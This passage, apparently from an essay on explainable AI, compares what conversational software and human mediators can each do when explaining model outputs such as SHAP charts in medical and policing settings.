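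The better check was to turn each label into a claim that code could test. A conversational tool could do the same with its answers before displaying them. If the breadmaking assistant had been required to support each sentence with a computed result, it would have had to drop the remark about thickness or run another analysis. This works only for claims that the available data can confirm or refute.

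### How much of a mediator's work software can do

Software now does some of the six jobs of a human mediator well, and others only in part:

| Job | What software can do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Operating the tool | Run the right analysis from a typed question | It sometimes picks the wrong function |
| Explaining the display | Describe a chart and answer questions about it | The best evidence comes from lay people |
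| Translating terms | Put statistical results into ordinary language | It can get the specialist's own field wrong |
| Choosing the next question | Suggest questions | Nobody has shown that the suggestions expose mistakes |
| Warning about limits | Correct misreadings that its designers have listed | It has to recognise the misreading from a question |
| Vouching for the result | Report how the model did in tests | It can't take responsibility for the advice |

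Software has taken over operating the tool more completely than any other job. An engineer no longer needs to know which tab holds the SHAP chart, or what the chart is called. This saves time, but it doesn't mean the engineer understands the model any better.

Software needs the most care when it is used to vouch for a model's output. A well-written answer can make a doctor more confident even if nobody meant it to. Barbu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 63 surgeons and physicians rated explanations in clinician-friendly formats higher for trust and acceptance than raw SHAP charts.

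A human mediator also knows things that a conversational tool's functions can't look up. The Dutch intelligence officers worked out from police records that the system was assigning burglaries to the wrong hour. A conversational tool for the same system could have listed the variables behind each prediction, but it would have repeated the wrong hour unless someone had given it a way to check it.

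The Explanation Navigator addresses a misreading only when the user asks about it. The experiment required participants to ask questions, and the instructions suggested some about the chart's limits. But a cardiologist who sees a long creatinine bar and feels sure that a higher value would raise the predicted risk has no reason to ask. A colleague looking at the same screen might hear the cardiologist tell a patient this and speak up.
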